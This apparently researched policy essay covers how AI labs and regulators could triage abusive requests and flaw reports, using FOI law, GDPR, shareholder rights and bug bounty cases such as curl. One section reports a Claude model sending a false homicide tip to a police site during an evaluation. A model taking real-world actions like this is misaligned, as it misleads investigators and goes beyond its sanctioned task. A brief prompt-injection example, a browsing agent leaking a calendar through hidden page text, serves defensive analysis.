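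The FOIA Advisory Committee's subcommittee made only one formal recommendation, that agencies regularly check whether they have enough staff and technology for their workload. People who process requests have an interest in larger staffs, but the backlog figures support them. The Department of Veterans Affairs lost 39% of its records team, and its backlog rose from 1,539 requests in 2024 to 3,549 in 2025. Making it harder for people who use AI to file requests would not replace the lost staff.

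AI can also help those receiving requests handle both kinds of flood, because it can sort many messages or summarize a long one. Governments introduced AI tools in response to a quarter of the surges Schmitz and colleagues found, usually for a single step such as spotting fake medical certificates. In the United States, nearly a fifth of federal agencies use machine learning to help with records requests, according to National Archives figures cited in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency*. That opinion piece argues for letting the public get records through an AI system without waiting for officials. It concedes that such a system could accidentally disclose sensitive information, but points out that people make the same mistake.

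When an AI model handles requests for safety information, its mistakes can be serious. If it groups two unrelated questions together, an employee can separate them later, but nobody can take back a description of a safeguard's weak point once it has been sent. A requester may also hide instructions in a message to manipulate the model. An office can save most of the staff time that AI could save by using it to find duplicates, summarize requests and draft replies, while a person approves every release of sensitive detail and every refusal.

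### Judging the request and not the drafting

Under the ICO's guidance of October 22, 2026, using AI does not by itself make a request invalid. A public authority must answer unless the request fails the law's basic requirements, such as giving the requester's name. Even a request that cites a nonexistent legal ruling can be valid, since people made mistakes before they had AI. Some of the US records staff in the survey, by contrast, wanted software to screen out and delete requests written by chatbots.

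Under the guidance, staff can also tell a requester that the AI got the law wrong, or ask what an unclear request means. If answering would exceed the legal cost limit, they must help the person narrow the request. The ICO also offers wording that authorities can use on their websites to ask people to check that the AI has requested only what they need. Authorities can still refuse requests that are vexatious or repeat earlier ones.

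This is the better approach, mainly because staff can't reliably tell who used AI. It also protects people who need AI's help, such as those writing in a second language. Respondents to the US survey said that talking to requesters and agreeing on a narrower question was their most common successful strategy. These discussions take time, however, and the requester has to be willing to cooperate.

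It also depends on having a person to talk to. When authorities suspect that a bot has filed a request on its own, the ICO refers them to its rules on what counts as a valid request. Newsroom America reports that California has gone further and passed a law under which AI systems are not members of the public.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where Philadelphia's police collect information about open homicide cases. The tip indicated that the sender might know something about one of the murders, though the model had no information about it. Anthropic had given the model the task of thinking up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

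The site's records show the tip marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it 81 days later from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behavior and describes the real-world impact as minimal. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), most of the cases were found in a review of test transcripts that began in July. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring catches such behavior. It has not said how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so outsiders cannot work out how often this happens.

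The usual deterrents are hard to apply because no person wanted the tip sent or weighed the possible gains and losses. A fee might have stopped the model, but it would also have stopped witnesses. Marking the tip as spam kept it from detectives, but one success is little evidence of how many real tips the same filter discards. A strict filter for machine-sounding text could discard a tip from a witness who used a chatbot to translate.

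The site had kept the rejected message, so when Anthropic got in touch, the police could find it and confirm what had happened to it. An AI regulator should also keep the reports it filters out for a set period. It should give labs a way to withdraw reports that their models sent by mistake, because the company running a model has logs that the receiver of a form will never see.

### What a small office should copy

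A lab or AI regulator with two or three people on its disclosure channel should start with a short form, a word limit and a rule that people send attachments only when asked. This takes little effort and addresses overlong requests, the more common problem in the study by Schmitz and colleagues. It should also publish answers to common questions so that staff can reply to repeat questions with a link.

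A lab should also handle quick questions separately from slow ones. Many US agencies already sort requests into separate tracks by difficulty. Suppose a lab has 30 staff hours a week, and a letter that takes 133 hours to answer arrives just before 40 questions that take half an hour each. If the lab works strictly in order of arrival, the questions wait more than four weeks. If it reserves 20 hours a week for short questions, it answers all of them in the first week, and the letter takes about 13 weeks. Urgent flaw reports need their own track, since a serious danger may take a long time to explain.

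Limits should apply only to requests for information, and should cover the staff hours spent on them as well as their number. An identity check is reasonable for someone who wants sensitive details, but it isn't needed for public answers or for reports of danger, which people should be able to send anonymously. Fees are not worth adopting, because they would bring a small office too little money to make up for deterring people.

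The office should settle all this before a flood arrives. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to fall back on friction in a crisis because nothing else is fast enough, and a small lab will be under the same pressure. If it has to impose a temporary cap, it should announce an end date with it and exempt reports of imminent harm.

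## Refusing a request as abusive

Unlike word limits and separate queues, which apply to everyone, refusing a request as abusive requires someone to judge that particular request. Bodies that do this consider how much work the request would cause, what the filer has sent before, whether the filer has a bad motive such as harassment, and whether they have a good enough reason for wanting the information. Usually, the body has to prove a bad motive and the filer has to show a good reason.

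Whether a lab refuses a request as abusive can depend on the test it uses. Suppose a university researcher has sent an AI lab 14 questions about its safeguards and complained online about the replies. The researcher now sends a fifteenth, which would take a day to answer, and plans to use the answer in a lawsuit against the lab. A test based on workload favors answering, because a day is little work for a large company, but a test based on past filings might not, because of the 14 earlier questions. The lab could also treat the online complaints as harassment, and a lab that accepts only research as a reason would refuse because of the lawsuit.

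### The UK test: burden, motive, value and harassment

Section 14(1) of the UK's Freedom of Information Act lets public bodies refuse vexatious requests but does not define "vexatious". The working definition comes from the case of Alan Dransfield, who asked Devon County Council for records about lightning protection on a footbridge. The request was short and polite, but Dransfield had been writing to the council about related matters for years. A lower tribunal ruled in his favor, but on appeal the Upper Tribunal held that it had applied the wrong legal test and that the request was vexatious.

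Panopticon's *Vexatious and manifestly unreasonable requests* quotes the ruling's test, which is whether a request is a "manifestly unjustified, inappropriate or improper use" of the Act. The judge suggested weighing the burden on staff, the requester's motive, the request's value or serious purpose, and any harassment or distress to staff. The Court of Appeal agreed with the result in 2015 and stressed that the standard for refusing a request is high. It looked mainly at whether the requester had any reasonable basis for thinking the information would be valuable to anyone.

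The value of a request can outweigh the heavy burden of answering it. ICO's *Does the value and purpose of the request justify its impact?* describes requests about a school's use of a charity account, made after an audit found a serious breakdown in the school's governance. The requests meant a lot of work, but the regulator decided they were not vexatious.

How burdensome a request is depends on who has to answer it. ICO's *How do we consider burden, motive and harassment?* describes a parish council that had received 215 emails about a land dispute. Handling them took five hours a month, which was a lot for a part-time clerk and some volunteers, and the tribunal found the latest requests vexatious. In another case, the Cabinet Office argued that few of its officials had the experience to review files on Libya. The tribunal rejected this argument because most public bodies are short of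 staff, and the right to information would mean little if that were an excuse. By the same reasoning, a lab with thousands of employees should not be able to call a request burdensome because it assigned only two people to the inbox.

A long record of requests counts against a requester, but less so if the body answered the earlier ones badly, because a lab that sends three evasive replies has partly caused the fourth question. The ICO also warns that journalists often use one answer to work out what to ask next, so a changing series of requests may be an investigation. It may also be what the Dransfield ruling calls "vexatiousness by drift". In one case, a man spent 15 months disputing the authenticity of a painting with Arts Council England and other bodies, then asked for all the information his own emails had generated. The tribunal saw little public interest in that request.

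Most refusals on procedural grounds don't accuse the requester of anything. According to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026), 39 UK central government bodies received 20,592 requests from January to March 2026. They refused 158 as vexatious, 50 as repeats, and 2,196 because answering would have cost too much. A cost refusal requires no finding about the requester's character, and the requester can respond by asking for less.

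The cost limit, however, counts the time needed to find information but not the time needed to read and redact it. Public bodies therefore turn to section 14 for requests that are quick to search for but very slow to redact. The ICO's *How do we deal with a single burdensome request?* explains that even a person's first request can be vexatious if it would be "grossly oppressive" and its value does not justify the work. In the Upper Tribunal's *Home Office v Information Commissioner and Cruelty Free International* (2019), a campaign group lost because of the burden its request would impose. AI safety records will often raise this problem, since a lab might find a year of test logs in minutes but need weeks to remove details that an attacker could use. Offering a smaller sample would usually be better than calling the requester vexatious.

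### Proving a bad motive: the Brillen Rottler case

In 2023 a man in Austria, known in the case as TC, signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician. Thirteen days later he asked the company what personal data it held about him, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to do. The company refused, citing blog posts and lawyers' newsletters describing how TC signed up for companies' newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. TC said his request was genuine and claimed at least €1,000 for the harm the refusal had done him. The company asked a court to rule that it owed him nothing.

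If the company's account is right, TC had no use for the data and could make money only from a refusal or a mistake, so a proper answer would have given him nothing to claim for.

The GDPR lets companies refuse "excessive" requests and gives repetition as an example. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the request was TC's first to the company. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on March 19, 2026 that even a first request can be excessive if the person made it with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating grounds for compensation.

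The company must prove abuse unequivocally. According to the data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, it has to show two things. First, the request meets the formal conditions but doesn't serve the purpose of the right, which is to let people check how others use their data. Second, the person intended to gain an advantage by setting up the conditions for it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A request for access to one’s own personal data may be considered* (2026) lists evidence that can matter: whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved. A public record of serial claims also counts, but only if other evidence supports it, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data* (2026).

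The burden of proof falls on the company because refusal is an exception to its duty to help people use their rights, and the court reads such exceptions narrowly. There is also a practical reason, which is that if requesters had to prove their good faith, a company could refuse anyone it disliked, knowing that only some could afford to challenge the refusal.

The court also made serial claims less profitable. People can get compensation for a wrongful refusal only if they show real damage that was not mainly caused by their own conduct. This limit may do more good than the power to refuse, because a company that is unsure about a requester can simply answer, and a person who set up the dispute has little to gain from its mistakes. The local German court still had to apply these rules to TC.

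*datenschutz notizen* expects few organizations to meet the standard, because most can't see what a person has sent to others. An AI lab would have the same difficulty with a strategic requester who writes to five labs. The labs could share a list of suspected abusers, but if one lab listed a critic by mistake, all the others would suspect that person too.

Wanting information for a lawsuit is not abusive in itself. In *FT v DW* (2023), the same court held that a dental patient could get a free copy of his records to prepare a possible malpractice claim. The patient believed he had already been harmed when he asked, whereas TC allegedly planned to produce the harm by asking.

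EU lawmakers may loosen the standard. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would let companies refuse requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than data protection, and would require only reasonable proof of abuse. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this would weaken an important way to uncover unlawful data use and discrimination. The objection is strong, because a company might refuse a journalist who wants the data partly for a story. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, moved back toward the court's approach by making refusal depend on an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states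 agreed on their position in October and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February.

### Showing a good reason: shareholders in Delaware

Shareholders of a Delaware company who want to inspect its books and records must first give their reason. Section 220 of the state's corporation law allows them to inspect certain records for a "proper purpose", meaning one reasonably related to their interest as shareholders. The rule matters more for AI safety now that labs are selling shares to the public. Anthropic, which was set up as a Delaware company, did so in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. A private company can largely choose its shareholders, but once it is listed, a safety researcher or a rival's employee can buy a share.

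Investigating suspected wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has some evidence for the suspicion. In *Seinfeld v. Verizon* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court called this requirement the lowest possible burden of proof, but still ruled against a shareholder who had only a suspicion. A shareholder in an AI lab might meet the requirement with an incident report suggesting that directors ignored a known danger. Curiosity about how the lab monitors its models would not be enough.

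The reason also has to be the shareholder's own. In *Simeone v. Walt Disney* (2023), a shareholder asked for records about Disney's opposition to a Florida education law. The Delaware court found that the purposes belonged to the lawyers who had recruited him, and that he had no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing. In *Pillsbury v. Honeywell* (1971), a Minnesota case, a man bought shares in Honeywell because he opposed its production of fragmentation bombs, then asked for its weapons records. The court refused because he was concerned about the war, not his investment. A shareholder worried about AI would therefore do better to ask about risks to the company than about risks to the world. The distinction may matter less at a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose.

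Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and they generally get only formal documents such as board minutes and materials. The company can impose reasonable limits on how they use or share the records. The changes help protect against a competitor, who might still learn the board's plans but would be unlikely to get technical files. They also make it unlikely that a safety researcher could get test results this way.

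A purpose test does little to stop requesters who lie about their purpose. A rival's employee can claim to be investigating mismanagement and pass, while an activist who admits to opposing the company's product is refused.

### Barring people who keep filing

Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Appeals Under the Freedom of Information Act* (2018) lets a public agency ask the state's Freedom of Information Commission to declare someone a vexatious requester. If the commission agrees, the agency can ignore that person's requests for up to a year. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Talk to the hand* (2026) describes Connecticut as the first state to give an independent body this power.

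In Connecticut, an agency that petitions the state's FOI commission for relief from a vexatious requester must describe the requests in a sworn statement, including details such as their number, scope and language. The commission's director screens the petition before any hearing, according to Inside Investigator's *Vexatious requestor testing the limits of Connecticut's FOI laws*. The law does not define its main terms. Inside Investigator's *FOIC finds East Lyme resident vexatious for second time* reports that the commission relied partly on a dictionary when it gave a town and its school board a year's relief from a resident named Godbout. State courts have since rejected claims that the term "vexatious" was unconstitutionally vague as applied to Godbout and to another man, Matthew Olson.

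Godbout's second case suggests that a bar may only postpone the problem. The process can also be slow. Inside Investigator's *Superior Court rules against vexatious requester* reports that Stamford had to refile its petition against Olson because the commission did not act on the first one within the one-year legal limit during the pandemic.

A 2026 bill would extend the maximum bar to three years and let the commission consider threatening behavior unrelated to a request. A committee approved it 13–6, with supporters citing a rise in AI-generated requests. Officials need protection from threats, but a three-year bar would also block a valid question about a danger that arose in the second year. According to a comparison by the Maine Legislature, Pennsylvania has a narrower rule that lets an agency refuse repeated requests for the same record if they are an unreasonable burden, so the requester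 can still ask about other subjects.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties that result from their tips. Some people repeatedly apply for awards in cases they had nothing to do with. Since 2020 the SEC has been able to permanently bar a person who files three frivolous applications from seeking awards, after giving them a chance to withdraw the applications. In 2021 it issued its first bars, against two people who had each filed hundreds of frivolous applications.

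The bar covers only award applications, so the person can still send tips and the SEC can still learn from them. An AI lab could copy this by excluding someone from its bug bounty while continuing to read their flaw reports. But such an exclusion only works on people who want money. According to the SEC's annual report for fiscal 2024, two people submitted more than 14,000 of that year's roughly 25,000 tips.

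The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring online platforms to suspend people who often submit clearly unfounded notices of illegal content. The platform must warn them first and suspend them only for a reasonable time. It must consider the share of a person's notices that were unfounded as well as the number, which protects people who report a lot. For example, a child-safety charity that sends 1,000 notices, 20 of them clearly unfounded, has made as many mistakes as someone who sends 20 clearly unfounded notices and no others, but its error rate is 2% rather than 100%. Platforms must also publish how many people they suspend under this rule.

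Suspending a repeat filer is riskier when the reports concern dangerous AI behavior, since the next one might be true. A lab could instead put that person's reports in a slower queue and have someone skim them each week.

### Petitions filed to delay a rival

A drug company can file a citizen petition asking the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to approve a cheaper copy of its product. Some petitions raise real safety questions. But if a month's delay is worth $30 million to the company and a petition costs $300,000, even a 1% chance of that delay covers the cost.

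Companies have used the tactic often. Feldman and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, found that in some years about one in five of all citizen petitions to the FDA had the potential to delay a generic drug. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, studied petitions from 2011 to 2015 that could affect pending generics, most of them filed by brand-name companies. The FDA denied 92%. About four in ten were filed within six months of the end of a patent or other exclusive right, and nearly all of those failed.

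The denial rate alone doesn't show bad faith, because a petition filed in good faith can also be wrong. The timing is better evidence, since a company with a real safety concern would have little reason to wait until its monopoly was about to end.

In 2007 Congress let the FDA immediately deny a petition whose primary purpose is delay and which raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face. The agency did not use this power over the next decade, presumably because a company with good lawyers and scientists can nearly always raise a plausible question.

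Other parts of the same law don't depend on motive. The FDA may not delay approving a generic because of a petition unless the delay is necessary to protect public health, and it now has 150 days to decide on the petition. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the problem and who is paying them. The FDA's reports to Congress in the following years listed few delayed approvals. Critics suspect the true number is higher, because the agency often rejected a petition and approved the generic at about the same time.

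Punishing abusive filings afterward has been difficult. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that the company had made 43 filings with the FDA to protect an antibiotic from competition. The FDA had rejected the company's arguments and approved generics in 2012. The courts dismissed the case because the law the FTC relied on covered only violations that were happening or about to happen.

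### When the label protects the refuser

Officials can call a request vexatious because it is inconvenient. In East Windsor, Connecticut, the town wanted to charge a resident $20 per visit to look at documents and claimed her request was vexatious. The commission found that the town had broken the law and admonished it, according to Inside Investigator's *FOI fight in East Windsor ends with admonishment for town officials*.

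National governments make the same mistake. The UK Cabinet Office refused as vexatious a request for the manual it gives to staff who review sensitive records. In July 2025 the UK regulator overturned that refusal and ordered the department to respond again without relying on that ground (ICO, *Cabinet Office*, 2025). Ireland's information commissioner also saw more disputes over vexatious and similar refusals in 2025 (Office of the Information Commissioner, *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information*). Some of those refusals were sound. For instance, the commissioner agreed that 11 requests to one agency in four days were part of a manifestly unreasonable pattern.

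The temptation would be stronger for an AI lab, because the most persistent requesters have often found something wrong. A lab could also describe nearly any detailed question about safeguards as a possible attack, and outsiders would struggle to check the claim.

### How an accurate test goes wrong

Even a lab acting in good faith will refuse many honest requesters if abuse is rare. Suppose a test correctly identifies 95% of abusive requests and 95% of honest ones. The table shows the results of applying it to 10,000 requests.

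| Share of requests that are abusive | Abusive requests refused | Honest requests refused | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 5% |

In the first row, 9,900 requests are honest, and 5% of them is 495. Only 100 are abusive, so the test can catch at most 100. If $r$ is the share of requests that are abusive and $a$ is the test's accuracy for both kinds, the share of refusals that are correct is

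$$\frac{ar}{ar+(1-a)(1-r)}.$$

The 1% row is realistic for at least some channels, because the UK government bodies refused about 1% of their requests as vexatious or repeated. A refusal doesn't prove abuse, so the true share of abusive requests could be higher or lower.

A lab can avoid most of these errors by testing only requests that already show a warning sign, such as coming from someone who has filed 20 times in a month. If half of those requests are abusive, only 5% of the same test's refusals are wrong. The lab should not treat the warning sign as proof of abuse, because a journalist may also file that often.

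The lab can also have a second person review every refusal. If that person is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the 495 wrongful refusals fall to about 25, while the lab still refuses 90 of the 100 abusive requests. The benefit will be smaller if the second person reads the first one's reasons and tends to agree.

Appeals alone would do much less. If one in five wrongly refused people appeals and the appeal body corrects 95% of those errors, about 400 of the 495 errors remain. People often give up after a refusal, so a lab cannot count on appeals to find its mistakes.

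### Safeguards for a disclosure channel

A lab or regulator should refuse an abusive request but let the person send others. UK tribunals already take this approach, as in a ruling published by Open Court Data on a request to the Health and Safety Executive. The requester's history can still be evidence, as it was for Dransfield, but each new request needs its own decision. A regulator that temporarily bars someone should still accept their urgent reports of danger.

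The lab should give its reasons for refusing in writing. Telling an honest person only that their request is "vexatious" doesn't help them. The lab could instead explain that the request covers 40,000 pages, that checking them would take an estimated 300 hours, and that it could answer within a week if the person chose one model and one month. If the lab suspects a bad motive, it should set out its evidence so that the person can respond. It may have to leave out a detail that would expose a safeguard, but it should show that detail to whoever hears the appeal.

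An appeal against a refusal should go to someone outside the lab who can see the disputed records and order a new answer. It also has to be fast, because a researcher who wins after a year may find that the lab has already retired the model. Ten working days would be a reasonable limit for a question about a model in use, with more time for large sets of records. A missed deadline should not trigger the automatic release of sensitive records.

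If a lab published how many requests it refused as abusive, outsiders would be able to notice a sudden fivefold increase. The lab should also publish how many people appealed and how many won, since the number of refusals does not show whether those refusals were justified. Small labs could publish yearly totals to avoid identifying anyone.

None of these tests should apply to employees who report a danger. An employee may be angry with a manager, have a long history of complaints or hope for a reward, and still be right. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects people who have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true, and its preamble treats their motives as irrelevant. A motive test would lead the lab to investigate the employee before it investigated the danger. Someone should read every such report and check its claims, no matter how many reports the employee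 has made before.

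## Sorting true flaw reports from false ones

It is hard to tell whether a flaw report is true from who wrote it or how it is written. Someone has to check the claim, which can take hours even when a chatbot wrote the report in a minute. Software companies have long faced this problem with bug bounties, and AI labs have borrowed most of their methods from these programs.

### One report from submission to decision

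Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a lab's browsing agent, an AI system that reads web pages and acts for a user. If a page contains certain hidden text, the agent emails the user's calendar to a stranger. When attackers plant text to take control of an AI system, it is called prompt injection.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that the forms researchers fill in had between seven and 53 fields. Most collected the model's name but had no standard field for its version, or for whether the researcher had used the lab's website or another company's product. Developers need those details to find the fault. They also need to know whether the researcher has published the flaw or is about to, but only two of the forms collected that information.

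Next, staff follow the researcher's steps to see whether the agent sends the email. The public bounty policy that Anthropic posted in May 2026 requires a working proof of concept, meaning a demonstration that staff can repeat, and lets staff close false or theoretical reports from AI tools as "Not Applicable". Requiring proof also protects against fishing, in which a filer sends, say, 50 guesses to see which ones the lab confirms. The filer learns nothing if the lab confirms only what the filer has already demonstrated.

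Staff then check whether someone else has reported the same flaw. Anthropic pays only for the first report it can reproduce, and pays one bounty for several weaknesses with the same cause. A duplicate is still useful, because if three people have found the hidden-text trick independently, an attacker may find it too.

The lab also has to decide how serious the flaw is. A leaked calendar is more serious than a misspelled email but less serious than a stolen password. That decision determines how soon engineers work on the flaw and usually how much the researcher earns.

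Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. The team behind curl, a free program for transferring data, had a median first reply time of under an hour during the first five and a half years of its bug bounty. It typically needed 36 hours to conclude that a report described a real security problem.

### A standard report and a shared hub

The same hidden text might work on several companies' agents, and the researcher would have to fill in a different form for each. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard AI flaw report, programs that accept a broad range of flaws and legally protect researchers, and a better way to send reports to every affected company.

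A standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, give the time, and name the policy the flaw violates. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, add that a report about a model's outputs should state how often the bad output appears. A "Disclosure Coordination Center" would forward each report to the companies and agencies that need it, and later to the public. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how companies could subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with the name of a Llama model.

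The paper FLARE-AI describes a system of the same name for reporting AI flaws. Its form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing evidence of such material can be illegal, so the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities. Everyone else can download the finished report or send it to dozens of organizations at once.

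Sending reports this easily also multiplies the time wasted on false ones. If 20 labs each spend four hours checking the same invented flaw, they waste 80 hours, while a hub that tested the claim before forwarding it would waste four. The FLARE-AI paper acknowledges that people could abuse its distribution system without access controls, and it leaves the effect on reporting rates and triage speed to future research. A hub should therefore check most reports before forwarding them, except those about urgent dangers it can't test itself.

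The legal protection in the 2025 proposal is a safe harbor, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers without evidence that they broke its testing rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven major developers gave outside researchers comprehensive protection. Anthropic's 2026 policy promises not to sue people who research and report vulnerabilities in good faith, but Anthropic alone decides who qualifies. The promise doesn't mention account suspensions. Because it covers research done under a policy that puts jailbreaks out of scope, someone who reports a jailbreak can't be sure of protection.

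A safe harbor can exclude extortion. Anthropic's doesn't cover anyone who demands payment as a condition of disclosure or threatens to release a flaw irresponsibly. An outside body could decide disputed cases, to keep a lab from withdrawing protection over an embarrassing finding.

### What the labs pay for

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all pay for some AI flaws, but their public programs generally exclude jailbreaks.

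| Program | Pays for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public safety program | Hijacked agents, harmful agent actions, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks |
| OpenAI, private biology program | Jailbreaks that defeat its whole biosafety test | Other subjects |
| Anthropic, public program | Weaknesses in its code and infrastructure | Jailbreaks, harmful content, false answers |
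| Google, AI program | Attacks on users' accounts or data, among others | Jailbreaks, alignment problems |

OpenAI (2026) launched its public safety program in March to cover dangers that don't count as ordinary security weaknesses. The program may also pay for an unlisted flaw that has a direct path to user harm and a specific fix. OpenAI's private program accepts only approved researchers, and its top reward doubled to $50,000 in 2026. Google's program pays up to $20,000 (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*), and bonuses can raise that to $30,000 (TechRadar, *Google launches AI bug bounties*).

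The exclusions reduce the number of reports the bounty teams must sort. They are reasonable for a trick that makes a chatbot swear, but they also deny the public reward to anyone who finds a way to get instructions for a serious crime. Anthropic and Google still want to hear about such flaws through other channels. Anthropic takes these reports by email, which Longpre and Appel consider a poor substitute for a system that lets researchers report anonymously and stay in touch while the lab works on the flaw.

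### The curl project

curl runs on phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps 30 billion installations worldwide. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty on HackerOne, a website that handles flaw reports for many organizations. According to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, it confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000 before the payments ended in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, was one of seven people on its security team.

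In earlier years, over 15% of reports to curl turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the false reports were what Stenberg calls "AI slop", in which a chatbot had invented a weakness. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one that claimed an attack on a function that didn't exist in curl and included faked output from a debugging tool. Reports with no obvious sign of AI also got worse.

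Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours apiece. If four people spend one hour each, a report takes four person-hours. If $v$ is the share of reports that are real and $t$ is the average number of person-hours per report, the team spends $t/v$ person-hours for each real flaw it finds.

| Period | Share confirmed | Reports per real flaw | Hours per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
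| Earlier years | 15% | 6.7 | 27 |
| 2025 | 5% | 20 | 80 |
| April 2026 | 15.5% | 6.5 | 26 |

The 2025 figure would be 30 hours if three people spent half an hour each on each report, and 240 hours if four people spent three hours each. The calculation also treats every report as equally slow to check, but Stenberg found that the team could dismiss the worst reports in minutes and spent the most time on long, plausible ones. Some of that time was useful, since 19% of the first 477 reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing.

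Stenberg tried several ways to stop the bad reports. A form that made people declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banning users didn't stop them, because they could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming people helped a little, but new people kept sending bad reports.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. It went back to HackerOne on March 1, without the payments, because GitHub's reporting system lacked features the team needed. By April, 15 to 16% of reports were real again and they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, according to Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*. Nearly all of them appeared to involve AI.

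The curl team's workload did not fall as the reports improved. If the team received three reports a week in 2025 and six a week in April 2026, then at the assumed four hours per report, checking them went from 12 hours a week to 24. The team also had more real flaws to fix. By May it was getting more than one report a day, and Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that his wife had become concerned about his working hours.

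The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with paid support. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, only one person appears to have ignored the pause, and the maintainers came back rested. But the pause risked delaying a serious report. In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, and the team confirmed it within hours. If the researcher had found it on July 1, the report would have had to wait until August 3.

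Since October 26, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity weaknesses in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg hopes this will spread the work. Because attackers can also read public reports, curl still handles the most severe weaknesses privately.

### Why curl's reports improved

Ending the payments may have driven away people who were gambling on a reward, and the moves between platforms may have put off others. AI tools also got better at finding real weaknesses. Because these changes happened at nearly the same time, curl's figures can't show how much each one mattered.

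Stenberg himself was unsure what the early evidence showed. Reports had fallen by February 12, but he wrote in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that the switch to GitHub might have caused a temporary drop. Some AI slop had already reached the new inbox. Two months later, posting as bagder, he explained the better quality of reports by saying "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

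Other projects' experience supports that explanation. When Stenberg asked around in April, people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, and not all of those projects had recently stopped paying for reports and changed platforms. But the poll was informal, and people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. Better tools also explain the doubled volume more easily than the end of payments does.

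Payments may still have mattered. Without them, fewer people had a reason to send a doubtful report, while the new tools helped others find real flaws. Both effects would raise the share of real reports. But payments alone can't explain the earlier flood of reports, because bounty programs for comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails had no similar rise. A better test would compare projects that kept paying with similar ones that stopped, with all of them staying on the same platform.

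Google's experience suggests that better tools don't solve the problem everywhere. On October 1, 2026, six months after curl's reports had improved, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source reward program, which covers software whose code it publishes. Google attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It was still offering rewards of $100 to $31,337, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026).

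That fits the idea that money attracts bad reports, but Google gave no figures, and its software differs from curl's. The pause doesn't affect reports about the program's supply chain, such as weaknesses in how Google builds and distributes the code. Google has promised an update in early 2027 and is meanwhile directing researchers to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements.

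### Deposits, reputation and automatic tests

A deposit refunded only for successful reports would make random guessing unprofitable. Someone with a 1% chance of winning a $500 reward would win $5 per report on average, so a deposit of slightly more than $5 would remove the profit. For a $50,000 reward, the deposit would have to be about $505.

Stenberg rejected charging for reports because international payments and refunds create work, and because a charge would keep out some people with real findings. An AI lab could avoid most of the second problem by asking for a deposit only from people who want a reward, so that anyone could still report a flaw for free. Lowering the reward would discourage guessing without any deposits to manage, though it might drive away some professional researchers.

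Reputation scores give the receiver some information about people it has dealt with before. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a project closes a report as not applicable, but someone with a bad score can open a new account. Most people who report flaws to curl have never done so before, so a rule that accepted only established researchers would shut out most of them.

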